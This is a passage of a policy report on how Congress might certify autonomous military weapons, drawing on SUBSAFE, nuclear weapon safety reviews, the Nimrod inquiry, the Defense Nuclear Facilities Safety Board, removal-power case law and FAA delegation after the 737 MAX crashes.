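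Requiring a certificate would change the Secretary's incentives, though. A weak test office now means fewer delays, but under Kelly's bill, which has no waiver, it would hold up autonomous weapons because nobody could legally field them without a certificate. A Secretary who wanted drones quickly would then have a reason to hire testers. But the Secretary might instead press the director to approve weapons on thin evidence. Minimum test requirements would make that harder, as would a duty to send Congress the evidence behind each certificate.

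Congress has already tried to protect the office with general language. Section 904 of the 2026 defense authorization act requires the Secretary to request sufficient money for the director to carry out the office's duties. Four months after the act became law, the Pentagon asked for a third of the previous year's amount. It can argue that this is enough, since the act does not define "sufficient". In a joint spending agreement, House and Senate appropriators also expressed concern about the staff cuts, but ArcaMax noted that this language was not legally binding. A certification law would do better to specify a minimum number of full-time engineers and testers, restore the senior deputies, and give the director direct access to test data. Section 212 of the compromise authorization bill, which concerns the deputies and the annual reports, may already cover part of this.

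The test director still seems the best choice among the existing officials, because Congress can rebuild the director's staff in a few budget cycles. A chief technology officer has an interest in technology succeeding, and Congress cannot remove that conflict.

### A robotics command that tests its own weapons

Another proposal could undercut any certifier by giving a new command control of the evidence. Section 917 of the Senate committee's authorization bill would provide for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with "special test and evaluation authorities" and limited powers to buy equipment, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). According to PRIA's online summary of the bill, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the commander would become the "main operational test authority" for such systems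 and could buy prototypes and test equipment under contracts of up to $20 million each. Arms Control Today lists "operational employment" among the command's duties, so the command would also help to use the weapons it tested.

How much this matters depends on what "test authority" means in the section. Each military service already has an agency that runs its operational trials under the test director's oversight. The director's role would survive if the commander took over only the agencies' work on drones, but Kelly's certificate would lose most of its value if the commander replaced the director for these systems. A drafter should check the section's wording rather than rely on a summary website, and then check whether the compromise bill kept that wording.

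Users could make good testers, since troops who must rely on a drone have a strong reason to find out whether it works, and drone crews know tricks that a central office would miss. But this command's purpose would be to get autonomous systems into service, and a failed test would count against it. Its crews would also be more likely to notice System A missing tanks than attacking farm trucks, because only the first problem interferes with their mission.

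Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command worsens the conflict. Vincent reported that Hegseth said in September the Pentagon would "fuse procurement with operations at scale". If Congress approves both ideas, one four-star commander could buy System A, test it and send it into combat. The command could still supply crews, ranges and data, so long as the director approved its test plans, sent observers and received the raw results. The commander should have no say in the careers of the people who score the tests.

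### What the Navy changed after losing Thresher

The strongest evidence for certification inside the military comes from submarines. USS Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. A Navy court of inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably burst in the engine room. Seawater then probably shorted out electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor, and ice may have blocked the compressed air that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the boat up. Some later analysts think an electrical fault came first.

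The Navy had a warning during Thresher's last stay in the shipyard, when workers used ultrasound to test 145 of its brazed pipe joints and found about 14% of them below standard. Thresher had thousands of such joints, and the yard did not test the rest before the boat sailed.

Within months the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a certification program deliberately limited to the parts that keep water out of a submarine and those that let a crew recover from flooding. For these parts, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning a record of an observation, measurement or test that somebody else can verify. Without that record, the Navy treats a part as uncertified, even if it looks sound or an experienced welder says the joint is good.

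SUBSAFE also divides authority inside the Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains the Navy's ships. A program manager controls cost and schedule but can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has accepted, and so cannot relax a requirement to meet a deadline. A safety office audits each submarine and the shipyards and suppliers that work on it. All three are part of the same command, so SUBSAFE shows that a certifier inside the military can be effective.

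Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told the House Science Committee in 2003 that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion did not have a SUBSAFE certificate, and no submarine with one has ever sunk.

The comparison somewhat overstates the program's effect. Many of the early losses involved primitive boats, and only three of the 16 came in the 18 years after the Second World War. One of those three sank after a battery fire and another after a collision, and rules about flooding might not have prevented either loss. Yet even at the postwar rate of one loss every six years, the Navy would have lost about ten submarines since 1963. Better designs and training probably explain part of the improvement, but SUBSAFE very likely contributed too.

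After a run of lapses in the early 1980s, the Navy reviewed the whole program and gave the safety office more independence. But from 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches of steel for submarine hulls. Her records looked like objective evidence, and the auditors missed the fraud. A certifier of System A would need to repeat some of the contractor's tests, because auditing the paperwork would not reveal invented results.

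### Nuclear weapons and the one-in-a-billion standard

Reviewers of nuclear weapons face a different problem, because a single failure would be intolerable and nobody can test for it directly. Before a nuclear weapon system enters service, a Nuclear Weapon System Safety Group studies the weapon, the aircraft or missile that carries it, and the crews' procedures. Its members come from several military organizations and from the civilian agency that builds the warheads. They look for "positive measures" (features or procedures that exist mainly for safety) against a nuclear explosion in an accident, an unauthorized launch, an inadvertent launch, and theft or other loss of control. The group also proposes safety rules, which senior officials must approve before units may operate the system. Further studies follow while the system is in service and after major changes.

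Warhead designers also work to numerical limits that date from 1968. The chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire. Showing a rate below one in a billion at 95% confidence would take about three billion trials without a detonation.

Engineers rely on simple physical barriers whose behavior they can analyze, so the safety argument does not depend on complicated electronics working correctly. A "strong link" keeps electrical power away from the warhead's detonators until it receives a signal that stray current is extremely unlikely to imitate. A "weak link" is a part that fails early in a fire and leaves the warhead unable to detonate.

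No American nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, although the Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. The barriers and reviews are part of the reason. In 1968, the Air Force also stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air, which removed many chances for a crash.

The military was sometimes slow to act on safety reviewers' warnings. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) recounts how engineers at Sandia National Laboratories warned in 1974 that older weapons on alert aircraft might not be safe in a fire. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney did not take one type of missile they were worried about off alert bombers until 1990. The experts were inside the system throughout, but they could not make the military act. In 2007, after people failed to follow good, approved procedures, an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from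 North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing that the warheads were aboard.

### Nimrod and Britain's aviation regulator

Britain's experience shows what can happen when the officials who manage a program also judge its safety. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, a danger that had been present in the design for decades.

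The Nimrod had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The Ministry of Defence's project team accepted the work, and so did QinetiQ, the company acting as independent adviser. Most of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

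Haddon-Cave also blamed the ministry's organization. Years of budget cuts and restructuring had distracted managers and weakened the chain of people responsible for safety. The cuts to the American test office also removed experienced people before anyone had studied the effects, though the comparison is imperfect because that office tests weapons and does not maintain them.

Britain's Ministry of Defence created the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. It writes the rules for military flying, examines the designs of new aircraft, audits the organizations that operate them, and can restrict or withdraw approvals. Named commanders, known as duty holders, are personally responsible for risks to life in their units. In 2015 the authority became part of a wider Defence Safety Authority, whose charter comes from the defence secretary. The aviation authority is still part of the ministry,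 but it is outside the chains of command responsible for buying and flying aircraft.

The authority's experience with drones is mixed. The British Army ordered its Watchkeeper surveillance drone in 2005 and expected it around 2010. The authority approved the design in 2013, and at least five of the aircraft crashed between 2014 and 2018. In the 2018 crash, the drone's software did not register the touchdown, so the drone automatically began to climb away. The crew thought it was still on the ground and cut the engine. The authority had examined the aircraft, but the failure was in how the software and the crew interacted, which is also the most likely weak point of System B.

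The airworthiness authority decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly, including for the people beneath it. A drone could meet every airworthiness rule and still select the wrong targets.

### What carries over to software

SUBSAFE's rules on evidence transfer well to software that stays fixed between updates. Such software is in one respect easier to certify than steel, because all copies of System A's recognition model are identical, whereas welds of the same design can differ. An inspector can confirm that a copy is identical by comparing the installed file's digital fingerprint with that of the certified file. The certifier could reject any test result that doesn't record the exact version, the test data and who ran the test. The Navy already uses similar rules to certify the software that steers its newest submarines, although conventional control software is far more predictable than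 a trained model.

The method for recertifying submarines after repairs would work poorly for neural networks. When workers open a certified part of a submarine, they record what they disturbed and recheck that part before the boat dives again. Engineers cannot isolate a change to a neural network in this way. If a contractor retrains System A to recognize a new type of tank, the drone's behavior toward buses may also change, and testing it only on the new tank would miss the problem. A model that keeps learning in the field is even harder to certify, because it soon differs from the tested version. Congress could prohibit System A from learning in the field until someone shows how to certify a model that does.

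Physical barriers are the most useful idea from nuclear safety, but they have limits. A separate circuit could disarm System A whenever it left its assigned area, regardless of the recognition software's output. But a nuclear weapon is supposed to stay inactive almost all the time, so its designers can block everything except one rare command. System A's crew launches it to attack, and no simple switch can distinguish a correct attack from an attack on a school bus. Testing is still needed to measure how often the drone makes mistakes, because barriers can only limit where and for how long it makes them.

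A technical authority for military AI could divide the work as the Navy does. It would set the requirements for software that selects or nominates targets, and program managers could not relax them. The operational test director would test each system and issue or refuse the certificate, and a separate audit team would check contractors' records and repeat a sample of their tests. This arrangement would need more people than Kelly's plan, but the official who wrote a standard would no longer be the only one to judge whether a weapon met it.

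The military's own interest in safety may be the hardest thing to copy. A submarine's crew dies if its welds fail, and the admirals who run SUBSAFE have usually served in submarines themselves. Aircrews have the same stake in their aircraft's safety. A mistake by System A or System B would mostly endanger civilians and soldiers in other units, who have no influence over the budgets or promotions of the officials who would certify the system.

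## Setting up an independent board outside the Pentagon

Hegseth could cut the operational test director's staff within weeks because the office is part of his department. An independent board, whose members do not answer to the officials who buy, build or use the systems it reviews, would be safer from such pressure, but it would have more trouble getting test data, security clearances and engineers. None of the 2026 bills would create one, so drafters have to learn from boards that Congress set up for other dangers. The closest model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which reviews the plants where the Energy Department builds and dismantles nuclear weapons and stores the waste. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines secret counterterrorism programs, and NASA has an Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel.

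### How much power to give a board

The most important choice is what happens when the board thinks a weapon is unsafe and the Secretary of Defense disagrees.

| Power | If the Secretary disagrees | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The Secretary can ignore it | NASA's panel |
| Advice that requires a public reply | The Secretary must reject it in writing and give reasons | The nuclear board |
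| Advice with a hold | The Secretary can field the weapon, but only after replying | None of these boards |
| Veto with an override | The President must personally overrule the board | None of these boards |
| Final veto | The military cannot field the weapon | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for civilian reactors |

The nuclear board reviews the design of each new facility, but Congress deliberately wrote its statute so that nothing the board does, or fails to do, may delay construction. The board also has no authority over the safety of the weapons themselves, although it can see weapons information that it needs for its work. The best American precedent for an outside board therefore covers only facilities, and a board that could stop the military from fielding a weapon would be new.

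### How the nuclear board works

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 through the defense authorization act. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the weapons plants had put production ahead of safety during the Cold War, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl made lawmakers doubt that the Energy Department could police itself. The board has about 110 staff, about two-thirds of them technical, to oversee roughly 100 facilities. Some work full time as inspectors at five of the department's ten sites.

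DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) sets out how a recommendation becomes action:

1. The board sends the Secretary of Energy a draft, and the Secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The board sends the final text and, unless it is classified, publishes it for public comment.
3. The Secretary has 45 days from publication to accept or reject it, in whole or in part. The board can allow another 45.
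4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board reaffirms or revises its advice. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to Congress.
5. If the Secretary accepts it, the department has 90 days to write a plan and a year to carry it out. If the work takes longer, the Secretary must explain the delay to Congress.

When the board finds an imminent or severe threat, it also sends the recommendation to the President, who decides.

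Even without extensions, an accepted recommendation can take more than 17 months to go from first draft to finished work. That pace suits a concrete building, but software can change much faster. If System A, the attack drone, received a significant software update every three months, it would be updated at least five times before the Pentagon's deadline for finishing work on advice about the original version.

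In the dispute over the Savannah River tritium plant, the mandatory reply forced the department to defend its decision in public, but the board had no penalty to impose when the department later stopped answering. In June 2019 the board recommended stronger controls at the plant because an accident could give many people radiation doses high enough to sicken or kill them. The department rejected the advice. Exactly a year after the recommendation, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the department's weapons plants, announced the Secretary's final decision and reasoning (NNSA 2020). In 2023 the board used another power, a reporting requirement that legally binds the Secretary, to request a yearly account of safety upgrades at the plant. The 2026 account was due on April 4, and the board was still waiting for it in July.

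### The fight over access

A board that cannot compel action depends on access to information. The nuclear statute entitles the nuclear board to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information it considers necessary. In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which set rules for how its staff deal with the board. The deputy secretary argued that the previous manual had blurred the difference between the department, which owns and regulates the plants, and the board, which advises it from outside. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that the order restricted access in ways the statute did not.

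Congress responded in December 2019 by amending the statute so that the Secretary may refuse information only to a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the information for their duties. The board and the Secretary must each report refusals to Congress twice a year. The department issued a new order in June 2020. In 2022 the board and the department signed an agreement under which the department would "fully cooperate", according to Exchange Monitor's *Deal makes clear DOE to fully cooperate with DNFSB fact finding*.

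The dispute over access resumed after about three years. In July 2025, DNFSB (2025) told Congress that it had no refusals to report. A year later, DNFSB (2026) listed eight and called its access problems "the most significant in its history". Some of these problems followed from a March 2026 memorandum in which two senior department officials told field offices not to share draft safety standards and to send doubtful requests to headquarters before answering. In an April letter to the Secretary, DNFSB (2026) replied that Congress had rejected the same position on drafts in 2019.

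The department has a fair point about jurisdiction, since not every building at a weapons site is a defense nuclear facility. Most of the public evidence about the refusals also comes from the board's own letters. But the results are hard to defend. The board could not finish reviewing the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at the Pantex plant in Texas, where a stray current could be extremely dangerous. In July it stopped posting its inspectors' reports while it and the department reviewed what was too sensitive to publish, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The dispute was still open in late November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board lacked access to databases and unredacted reports at the Nevada site.

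A law creating an AI board can close three gaps in the nuclear board's statute. First, the statute lets the board judge what it needs but does not specify who decides whether a subject is within its jurisdiction, an omission the 2026 memorandum relies on. Second, contractors must cooperate only as far as their contracts provide or they consent. An AI board would need the model, the training records and the raw test logs, which often belong to the contractor, so the law should make access a condition of every covered contract. Third, the statute sets no consequence for refusing the board. The nuclear board can issue subpoenas, but enforcing one against the Energy Department would mean asking a court to settle a dispute inside the executive branch, which judges are often reluctant to do. A simpler rule would bar the Pentagon from fielding a system while it is withholding evidence about that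 system.

### A five-seat board with one member

The nuclear board has five seats and cannot act without a quorum of three serving members. It has not been full since 2017. It fell to two members in January 2025, when Joyce Connery left. Thomas Summers's departure that October left Patricia Lee as the only member, with a term that runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Lee alone signed the July 2026 report on refusals.

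Congress had partly caused this by accident. Reviews in 2018 blamed feuding board members for poor morale and weak oversight, so the 2019 amendments also made members leave when their terms ended. A member could stay on only if leaving "would result in the loss of a quorum". By October 2025 the board had already lost its quorum, so the exception did not apply to Summers, one of its two remaining members, who had to leave.

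The statute provides only a weak fallback for such periods. For one year after the board loses its quorum, the chair can still make recommendations if another member agrees. Once Summers left, there was no other member to agree, and the year ran out in January 2026. The staff still inspect plants and write letters, which Congress can read, but in 2025 board officials worried that the department would take those letters less seriously. The department told GAO that the vacancies did not affect its daily dealings with the board. By April 2026, according to the board, some department officials were citing the lack of a quorum as a reason not to reply.

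The appointment rules also shorten members' service, because each five-year term starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty. Lee joined nearly two years into her term and cannot serve a second, because the statute allows reappointment only for members whom the Senate confirmed more than two years into a term. When a seat stays open for 180 days, the President must nominate someone or explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee, but this requirement has not filled the vacant seats.

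### Boards for privacy and spaceflight

The privacy board shows that outsiders can review very secret work. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007, with five members and a right to see executive branch records. In 2014 it reported on the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Its members, who had access to classified files, found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A majority recommended ending the program. Congress did so in 2015, though leaked documents and a court ruling also added to the pressure.

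A President can quickly silence a board like this one by removing its members. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members. One seat was already empty, so a single member remained and the board lost its quorum of three. The board's statute does not mention removal. A district judge ruled in May that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling.

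NASA's panel is easier to keep running but less independent. Congress created it after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a launchpad test in 1967. The NASA administrator appoints up to nine members, and as many as four can be NASA employees, so the panel would not count as independent in the sense used here. In April 2002 its departing chair, Richard Blomberg, told Congress that he had never been so worried about the safety of the space shuttle. Ten months later Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Blomberg had warned about aging equipment and postponed upgrades, not the foam that struck Columbia's wing, so following the panel's advice might not have saved the crew. Investigators nonetheless concluded that the panel had little influence, and all its members resigned in September 2003. Congress later required it to report every year to lawmakers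 as well as to NASA.

### Who can fire the members

Senators who want an independent board might begin with a clause letting the President remove members only for a reason such as neglect of duty, though such a clause is now much less useful than it was. Apart from impeachment, the Constitution doesn't say how officials lose their posts, so the Supreme Court has had to supply a rule. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent to remove a postmaster. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal without cause, because it considered their work partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress relied on that decision for ninety years to create dozens of independent commissions, but the Court narrowed it in a series of cases from 2010 onward.

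On June 29, 2026, the Court overruled it 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, so the President must be able to remove at will anyone who uses part of that power. The trade commission writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which the Court called executive. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new weapons board would lack.

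A board with a veto would almost certainly be using executive power, because deciding which weapons the armed forces may use is at least as close to the President's own duties as policing unfair advertising. The board's lawyers could point out that the Court stressed the regulation of private companies, whereas the board restrains the Pentagon. Even so, a drafter should assume that the President could dismiss every member without giving a reason.

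The answer is less clear for an advisory board, which would make no rules, decide no cases and sue nobody. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the Court declined to define the limits of executive power, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power". But his examples were federal courts and the Federal Reserve. Congress could include a clause protecting advisers and state that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes the clause down.

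Congress can also place a board in the legislative branch. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as writing that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". GAO already works this way. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the President cannot dismiss him or her. But the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so such a board could investigate and advise but not certify.

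Other protections do not depend on the removal clause. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, quorums and supermajority votes among the tools Congress still has. The law on acting officials does not let the President temporarily fill seats on a multimember board that governs an "independent establishment". The nuclear statute uses that phrase, and a drafter should copy it. Congress can also require the President to send it the reasons for any removal, as it does for the operational test director.

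### Seats, votes and clearances

The right quorum depends on the board's power. An advisory board should have a low one, so that vacancies or removals don't stop it from acting. Suppose each seat is filled 70% of the time, which is slightly better than the nuclear board's record. That board's yearly low points from 2015 to 2025 average 64% of seats filled. If vacancies were independent of one another, a board with a quorum of three would be unable to act about 16% of the time with five seats, but only about 3% of the time with seven. Seven seats would also have helped against removals like those at the privacy board. If the law allowed at most four members from one party, a President who dismissed the other three from a full board would still leave four, enough for a quorum.

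A low quorum is dangerous for a board with a veto. If four of seven members refused to certify a weapon, the President could dismiss all four, and with a quorum of three, the remaining members could approve it the next day. A safer rule would require four votes for any certificate, no matter how many seats are empty. On the same 70% assumption, the board would then have too few members to certify anything about 13% of the time. In practice it would be unable to certify more often than that, because a board with only four sitting members would need all four to agree. Requiring five votes would give the minority party a say in every approval when all the seats are filled, but it would also let that party block every new autonomous weapon for reasons unrelated to safety.

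The nuclear statute calls for members with expertise in a single field, nuclear safety. A board for military AI would need people who understand machine learning, test statistics, how operators use software under stress, the law of war and combat itself. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates for the nuclear board, which the President does not have to use. The nuclear board's members must come from civilian life and cannot have significant financial ties to the department or its contractors. A similar rule on financial ties would exclude current employees of most leading AI companies, because so many of those companies sell to the Pentagon, but it should let people serve after they leave and sell their shares.

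The department under review could quietly block board members by delaying or denying their security clearances. The Secretary of Energy, for example, decides who gets a clearance for nuclear secrets and can refuse information to anyone without one. The Pentagon's most secret projects, known as special access programs, also require officials to approve each reader separately. Congress could require a clearance decision within 60 days of a member's confirmation. It could also entitle cleared members to read about any program that contains a covered system, and require the Secretary of Defense to sign each refusal personally and send it to the defense committees.

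The nuclear statute caps the board's staff at 130 employees but sets no minimum. A minimum would protect an AI board better. The earlier estimate of 53 people covers only certification and leaves out targeting software and inspectors. The nuclear board can pay scientists outside the ordinary civil service scale, and an AI board would need that power even more. The nuclear board must also tell Congress each year whether the President's budget request is enough for its work, which is better than leaving that judgment to the Secretary, as the law does for the test office.

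The board should publish a short unclassified summary of each decision and send the full version to the defense committees. The Pentagon would need time to check the summary for classified information, but the law should limit that review, perhaps to 30 days. After that, the board could publish unless the Secretary identified a specific classified passage. Without a limit, the review could continue for months, during which the public would not know whether the board had objected.

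### The case against an outside board

The strongest form of the secrecy objection is that a complete set of the board's reports would describe the weaknesses of every American autonomous weapon, including the painted pattern that fools System A's camera. Foreign intelligence services would try hard to get these reports. The privacy and nuclear boards show that outsiders can work with secrets, but neither held a collection quite like this one. The best response is to keep the material on the Pentagon's own secure networks and send the board's engineers there, as the nuclear board does with its resident inspectors. This reduces the risk of a leak but makes the board more dependent on the department for access.

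Finding experts would be harder. People who can find a hidden flaw in a neural network can earn far more at an AI company, and many of the military's own specialists already work for the test office or the services, so a new board might just hire them away. Congress could lend the board engineers from the national laboratories and let it use the military's test ranges. The board would still compete for scarce specialists, which is a good reason to limit it to weapons that select targets and software that nominates them. Independence also doesn't guarantee good management. The nuclear board's employees gave it a satisfaction score of about 39 out of 100 in 2017, at the height of the feuding, although the score reached 70 in 2024.

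Officers may also worry that a certificate would weaken a commander's sense of responsibility. The Energy Department made a similar argument about its plants in 2018. The Nimrod disaster supports the worry, because managers relied on a safety document that an independent adviser had accepted. The law could state that a certificate covers the weapon's design and tested uses and is no defense for a commander who uses the weapon recklessly. An advisory board avoids most of this problem because the Secretary still makes and signs the decision. A board with a veto would divide responsibility. If troops died because the board refused a drone that would have protected them, the Secretary could not be held responsible for that decision.

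An extra review could also delay weapons that troops need, and an adversary could act during the delay. A statutory deadline would limit the delay, but Congress would also have to decide what happens if the board misses it. Automatic approval would reward officials who sent the board incomplete evidence. The review period should therefore start only when the board has the full test record.

### An advisory board and System A

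Both of the following designs have seven expert members who serve staggered six-year terms, with at most four from one party. The President would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them. After their terms ended, members could stay for up to two years until their successors arrived, whether or not the board had a quorum. The numbers are illustrative.

| Question | Advisory board | Certifying board |
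|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | Recommend changes; the Secretary must reply before fielding | Issue, limit or refuse the certificate that fielding requires |
| How does it decide? | By majority, with three members present | With four votes in favor, however many seats are filled |
| How long does it have? | 60 days, then 30 for the Secretary's reply | 90 days, with one extension of 45 |
| What if it misses the deadline? | The Pentagon may proceed | No certificate; the board explains the delay to the defense committees |
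| What if it has too few members? | The chair can still make recommendations | The test director can renew existing certificates but not grant new ones |
| When can the President remove members? | Only for cause, if the courts allow it | At will, with reasons sent to Congress |
| How many staff? | At least 60, mostly to audit other people's tests | At least 120, enough to repeat some tests |

Suppose the Army wants to field System A, a drone, and sends the advisory board a record of 299 trials without a failure. The board's engineers notice that testers ran all the trials in ten days, in one desert, with almost no civilian vehicles nearby. By day 60 the board has recommended using the drone only in open desert, turning off attacks after the radio link fails, and repeating the trials among ordinary traffic.

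The Secretary replies on day 90. He agrees to limit the drone to open desert and promises new trials within a year. He rejects the advice on the radio link, because an enemy will probably jam it in the battles where troops most need the drone. The Army can begin fielding System A the next day. The defense committees have both documents and could withhold money for the drone. A public summary records that the Secretary overruled the board about attacks after a loss of communications, but omits how the drone behaves when jammed.

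If the drone later destroys a farmer's truck after losing its link, nobody can claim that the danger was unknown. That prospect may make a Secretary more careful, but it would not have stopped the Secretary in this example. The hold on fielding matters mainly if the Secretary never answers. The Energy Department has missed the nuclear board's deadlines without consequence, but under this design System A could not be fielded until the Secretary replied.

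### A board with a veto and System A

The certifying board receives the same 299 trials and repeats some of them. It adds farm trucks to the range and finds that the drone attacks a few of them. It votes five to two against certifying attacks after the link fails. All seven members then approve a narrower certificate, which covers open desert with an operator watching and requires the Army to lock the other mode so crews cannot turn it on.

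The Army still wants a drone that works through jamming. The contractor adds a separate circuit that disarms the drone when it leaves its assigned area or has been out of contact for five minutes. It also retrains the recognition software on farm vehicles, and testers run new trials in traffic. If the results are good, the board can widen the certificate. The advisory board could have suggested the same changes, but the contractor would have had less reason to make them before the Army took delivery.

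The Secretary could instead ask the President to overrule the board. Whether the law should allow this, and how long an override should last, depends on how the law treats emergencies and the President's powers as commander in chief. The President could also dismiss the five members who voted no. A certificate needs four votes and the President could not appoint acting members, so the two remaining members could not certify the drone until the Senate confirmed at least two more. Until then, the board could not approve any new weapon, including a safer replacement for System A. A Senate majority that supported the President could confirm the new members within weeks, and the board could then approve the drone on the original evidence.

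## Limiting the contractor's part in certification

Even a board with a veto depends on the company that built the system. The company holds the training records, the test logs and the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves), and it employs the engineers who know the system's weaknesses. The company should not also decide what the certifier sees or judge its own product. Aviation regulators have depended on manufacturers in this way for decades, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly this can go wrong.

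### How manufacturers help certify their own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that a new airliner meets its safety rules before airlines may fly it. A large aircraft requires thousands of findings, and the law lets the FAA delegate them. For decades the agency appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers, who drew a company salary but answered to the FAA for this part of their work. In 2005 it created a system for authorizing whole units inside companies. Each company chose and managed its unit's members, who made findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit had roughly 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50.

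Delegating certification work to manufacturers has practical advantages. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. A manufacturer's engineers also know the design better than a visiting inspector does.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. At first, MCAS could act only at high speed and only if another sensor also registered a hard maneuver, and it could move the tail surface by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time.

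In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The new version could move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees, do so repeatedly, and act on data from a single faulty sensor. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. FAA flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not. Also in 2016, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

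Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted activation and respond within about four seconds. According to a House committee's investigation, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

On October 29, 2018, a bad sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the jet crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing all 157 people aboard.

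Deception was a cause as well as delegation. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which they could have done even if the agency had delegated nothing. But the people best placed to notice the change worked for Boeing, which had a strong reason to play it down because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing unit members who took part reported "undue pressure".

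### What Congress changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but reduced the company's control over it:

- the FAA approves new members of the manufacturer's unit and assigns them advisers from its own staff;
- company managers face penalties if they interfere with unit members' work for the FAA;
- manufacturers must disclose any system that can operate critical controls without a command from the pilots;
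- the FAA must validate the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on a critical system.

The evidence on whether this worked is mixed. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing had reorganized its unit, which left managers fewer chances to retaliate, but unit members could still suffer in pay decisions and layoffs. In January 2024, a fuselage panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had not reinstalled four bolts. That was a production fault, so it is weak evidence about how the FAA now certifies designs. But in October 2024 the inspector general found the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production ineffective. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that individual jets need before delivery. Boeing has not yet taken a wholly new airliner through the full reformed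 process.

A military certifier could reasonably let a contractor make routine findings, such as whether a drone's radio meets an existing standard. The certifier itself should make any finding about which targets the system selects or how people will respond to the system's mistakes. Delegating those findings would be riskier than delegation was in aviation, where company engineers can check a design against detailed FAA rules. Targeting software has no comparable rules, so a contractor's employee would have to invent the standard and also judge whether the product met it.

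### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Who judges the system | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The company | The 2023 Senate bill, S. 3312 | The company gains from a pass |
| Third-party assessment | A private firm, usually hired by the company | The Pentagon's cybersecurity program | Strict assessors may lose clients |
| Proof before contract award | Pentagon buyers, using evidence from the company | ARI's proposal | The finished system may not exist yet |
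| Government testing | Government testers with guaranteed access | Partly, the Pentagon's tests of Claude | The government needs its own experts |

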